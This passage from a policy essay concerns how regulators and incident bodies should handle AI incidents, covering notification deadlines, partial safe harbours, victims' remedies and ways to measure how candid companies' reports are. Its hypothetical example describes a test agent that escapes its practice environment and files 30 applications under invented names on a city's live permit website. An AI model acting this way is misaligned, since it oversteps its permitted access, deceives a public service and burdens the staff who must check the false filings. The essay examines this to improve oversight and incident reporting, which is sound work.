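| A company conceals or delays | The regulator, after asking the company to explain | What the company withheld, when it knew and when officials asked | Criticism of the incident itself |
| The final report | The head of the incident body | What went wrong, who should have prevented it and how well the company reported it | Penalties, which the regulator decides |

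On the first day, officials mostly know what the company has told them. If they criticise the company at once, they either use its own report against it or guess. Waiting does little harm when nobody is in danger. But support for waiting is weak, because it comes from the disclosure model and from what Australian security chiefs said they might do after ministers criticised Optus.

Warnings have much better support, and they should override confidentiality. Officials who name a company in a warning should add that the company reported the problem, if it did. This takes one sentence and shows other companies that officials notice who comes forward.

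When a company conceals information, the regulator should first write to it and set a short deadline, perhaps two days. If the company doesn't answer properly, the regulator can publish when it made each request and when the company replied. If the NTSB had done this during its argument with Boeing over the names of the door team, people could have judged both sides. A company that hides a continuing danger shouldn't get two days, because the public needs the warning immediately.

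The protocol delays criticism of incidents until the final report, which can be as harsh as the facts justify. By then the investigators have their evidence, and a company that knows the report is coming has a reason to correct its own account first, as Microsoft did.

### An example

Suppose a lab called Larch is testing an agent on a practice copy of a city's permit website. On 1 March the agent finds the live site and submits 30 applications under invented names. Larch discovers this on 20 March and tells the city and the incident body on 3 April.

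The agent's actions went unnoticed for 19 days, and Larch then chose not to report them for another 14. Officials should treat these delays separately. The first was a monitoring failure, which belongs in the final report. Whether the second made Larch's notice late depends on the deadline. Under a 72-hour rule, the notice was due on 23 March and came 11 days late, but it would have been on time under a 15-day rule like California's. Officials can fairly call a report late only if companies knew the deadline beforehand.

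The incident body says nothing on 3 April, because the incident isn't public yet. The city can speak about its own website whenever it likes. The regulator asks Larch to explain the delay, and a week later it issues this statement:

> Larch learned on 20 March that its test agent had sent 30 false applications to the city's permit website. It told the city on 3 April. Developers have three days to give notice, so Larch was 11 days late, and city staff spent that time checking applications they could have deleted. Larch says it was still searching its records, but it should have sent a short notice first. We will not criticize any developer for late notice if it reports within three days of finding an incident, however old the incident is.

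The final report comes out in July, and the head of the incident body introduces it:

> Larch gave a test agent access to the whole internet when the test needed only one practice website. The agent found the real permit site and sent it 30 false applications. A list of approved websites would have prevented this, and Larch didn't use one. Larch found the applications itself, reported them and has since restricted its agents' access. Other developers should restrict their agents' access before their next test.

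NIST, NSA and CISA already advise developers to limit agents to a strict list of approved network destinations where possible. An official can therefore fault Larch for ignoring a known precaution without relying on anything it said in confidence.

Criticizing companies for reporting late also carries a risk, because a company that has already missed the deadline may decide that never reporting is safer. Following the reasoning of the disclosure model, officials should criticize a company that never reported much more harshly than one that reported late.

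### Would a safe harbour reward carelessness?

If the regulator waived every penalty, a lab could save money by skipping safeguards and reporting the incidents that followed. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that faulty test environments caused the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that following cybersecurity standards that are several years old would have prevented them. If so, a full waiver would excuse companies for ignoring precautions they should have known about.

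A partial waiver avoids most of this problem. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator can make companies that report themselves pay slightly less than they would pay on average if they kept quiet. It could refuse this discount to companies that repeat a failure, haven't fixed the last one, or acted recklessly. The Institute for Security and Technology favours keeping liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. That seems right, since severe harms are difficult to hide.

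Politicians may resist even this. Justin Flores, a commenter on Accascina's article, thought lawmakers would struggle to justify giving AI companies the immunity that pilots receive. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without waiting for a report, while the public often learns of AI incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them. That difference is a good reason to introduce audits and record-keeping before a safe harbour, or at least alongside it.

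### What about the victims?

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does tell developers to coordinate with the people affected, but it is voluntary. Under the design proposed here, a company would lose its protection if it didn't promptly tell the victims and help repair the damage.

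The safe harbour should cover only government penalties. Victims could still sue and obtain the company's ordinary records, though not the detailed account it wrote for investigators. Many companies probably fear lawsuits more than fines, so some would still write guarded reports. But a business whose systems an agent damaged never agreed to take part in the test, and it shouldn't have to bear the loss so that the industry can learn.

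### Elected officials will still speak

Voters expect ministers to respond when an AI agent breaks into a public service, and a law forbidding them to criticise companies would be undemocratic and probably unworkable. The protocol can bind the incident body's staff but is only advice for everyone else.

The law can control what ministers receive, however. A minister's office would get the short notice but not the detailed account, so the minister couldn't reveal in an angry interview what a company had confided. The incident body could also send ministers a page of confirmed facts and dates. A minister who wants to criticise somebody would then have accurate information about delay, which is safer to criticise than the incident itself. If a minister gets the facts wrong, the body should publicly correct the error. Companies will know that none of this would have stopped an Australian minister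 from saying that Optus had left the window open.

### How to test the design

Reporting delay is the easiest to measure. Hoefer writes that at least three clocks were running in the case of the false police tip. Researchers should record when each incident happened, when the company discovered it, and when it told the victims and the government. Only the time between discovery and notification shows how willing the company was to report, since the time before discovery mostly reflects its monitoring.

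Researchers need a consistent way to score how candid companies' incident reports are. Arnold and Llerena list questions that were still unanswered after OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach, including how the company detected it, what instructions the agents had and whether there had been earlier warning signs. Researchers could choose ten such questions and give each report a point for every one it answers. Two people would score each report without knowing the company or the date, so that their opinions of either don't affect the result. Companies might learn to score well with bland answers, so researchers should also compare a sample of reports with what independent investigators later found.

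The share of incidents that outsiders find first would show how much companies are missing or hiding. Suppose companies report 30 incidents in a year, and auditors working independently find 12, nine of which the companies also reported. The auditors' other three make up 9% of the 33 known incidents. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of the total, including incidents nobody found. Companies reported nine of the auditors' 12, or 75%, so if those 12 were typical, the 30 reports represent 75% of about 40 incidents. The true total is probably higher, because companies and auditors both tend to find the obvious ones. The auditors would also have to search equally hard each year, or the share would change for reasons unrelated to the companies.

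To find out whether the safe harbour caused any improvement, the government could introduce it at different times for different companies, in random order. With five labs, protecting two and comparing them with the other three would prove little, because there are only ten possible pairs and the protected pair would come out as the best two by luck one time in ten. If one lab joined each quarter instead, there would be 120 possible orders, so improvements that followed the actual order would be much harder to dismiss as luck. However, each lab might have only a few incidents a quarter, and labs might copy one another before their turn came.

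Researchers could show company lawyers one of the two statements about Larch, chosen at random, and ask how they would advise a client that had just found a similar incident. The experiment would take weeks rather than years, and it would test the effect of criticism separately from that of fines and new laws. The lawyers' answers would show only what they intend to do, but choosing at random which companies officials criticise would be unfair, and ministers wouldn't cooperate.
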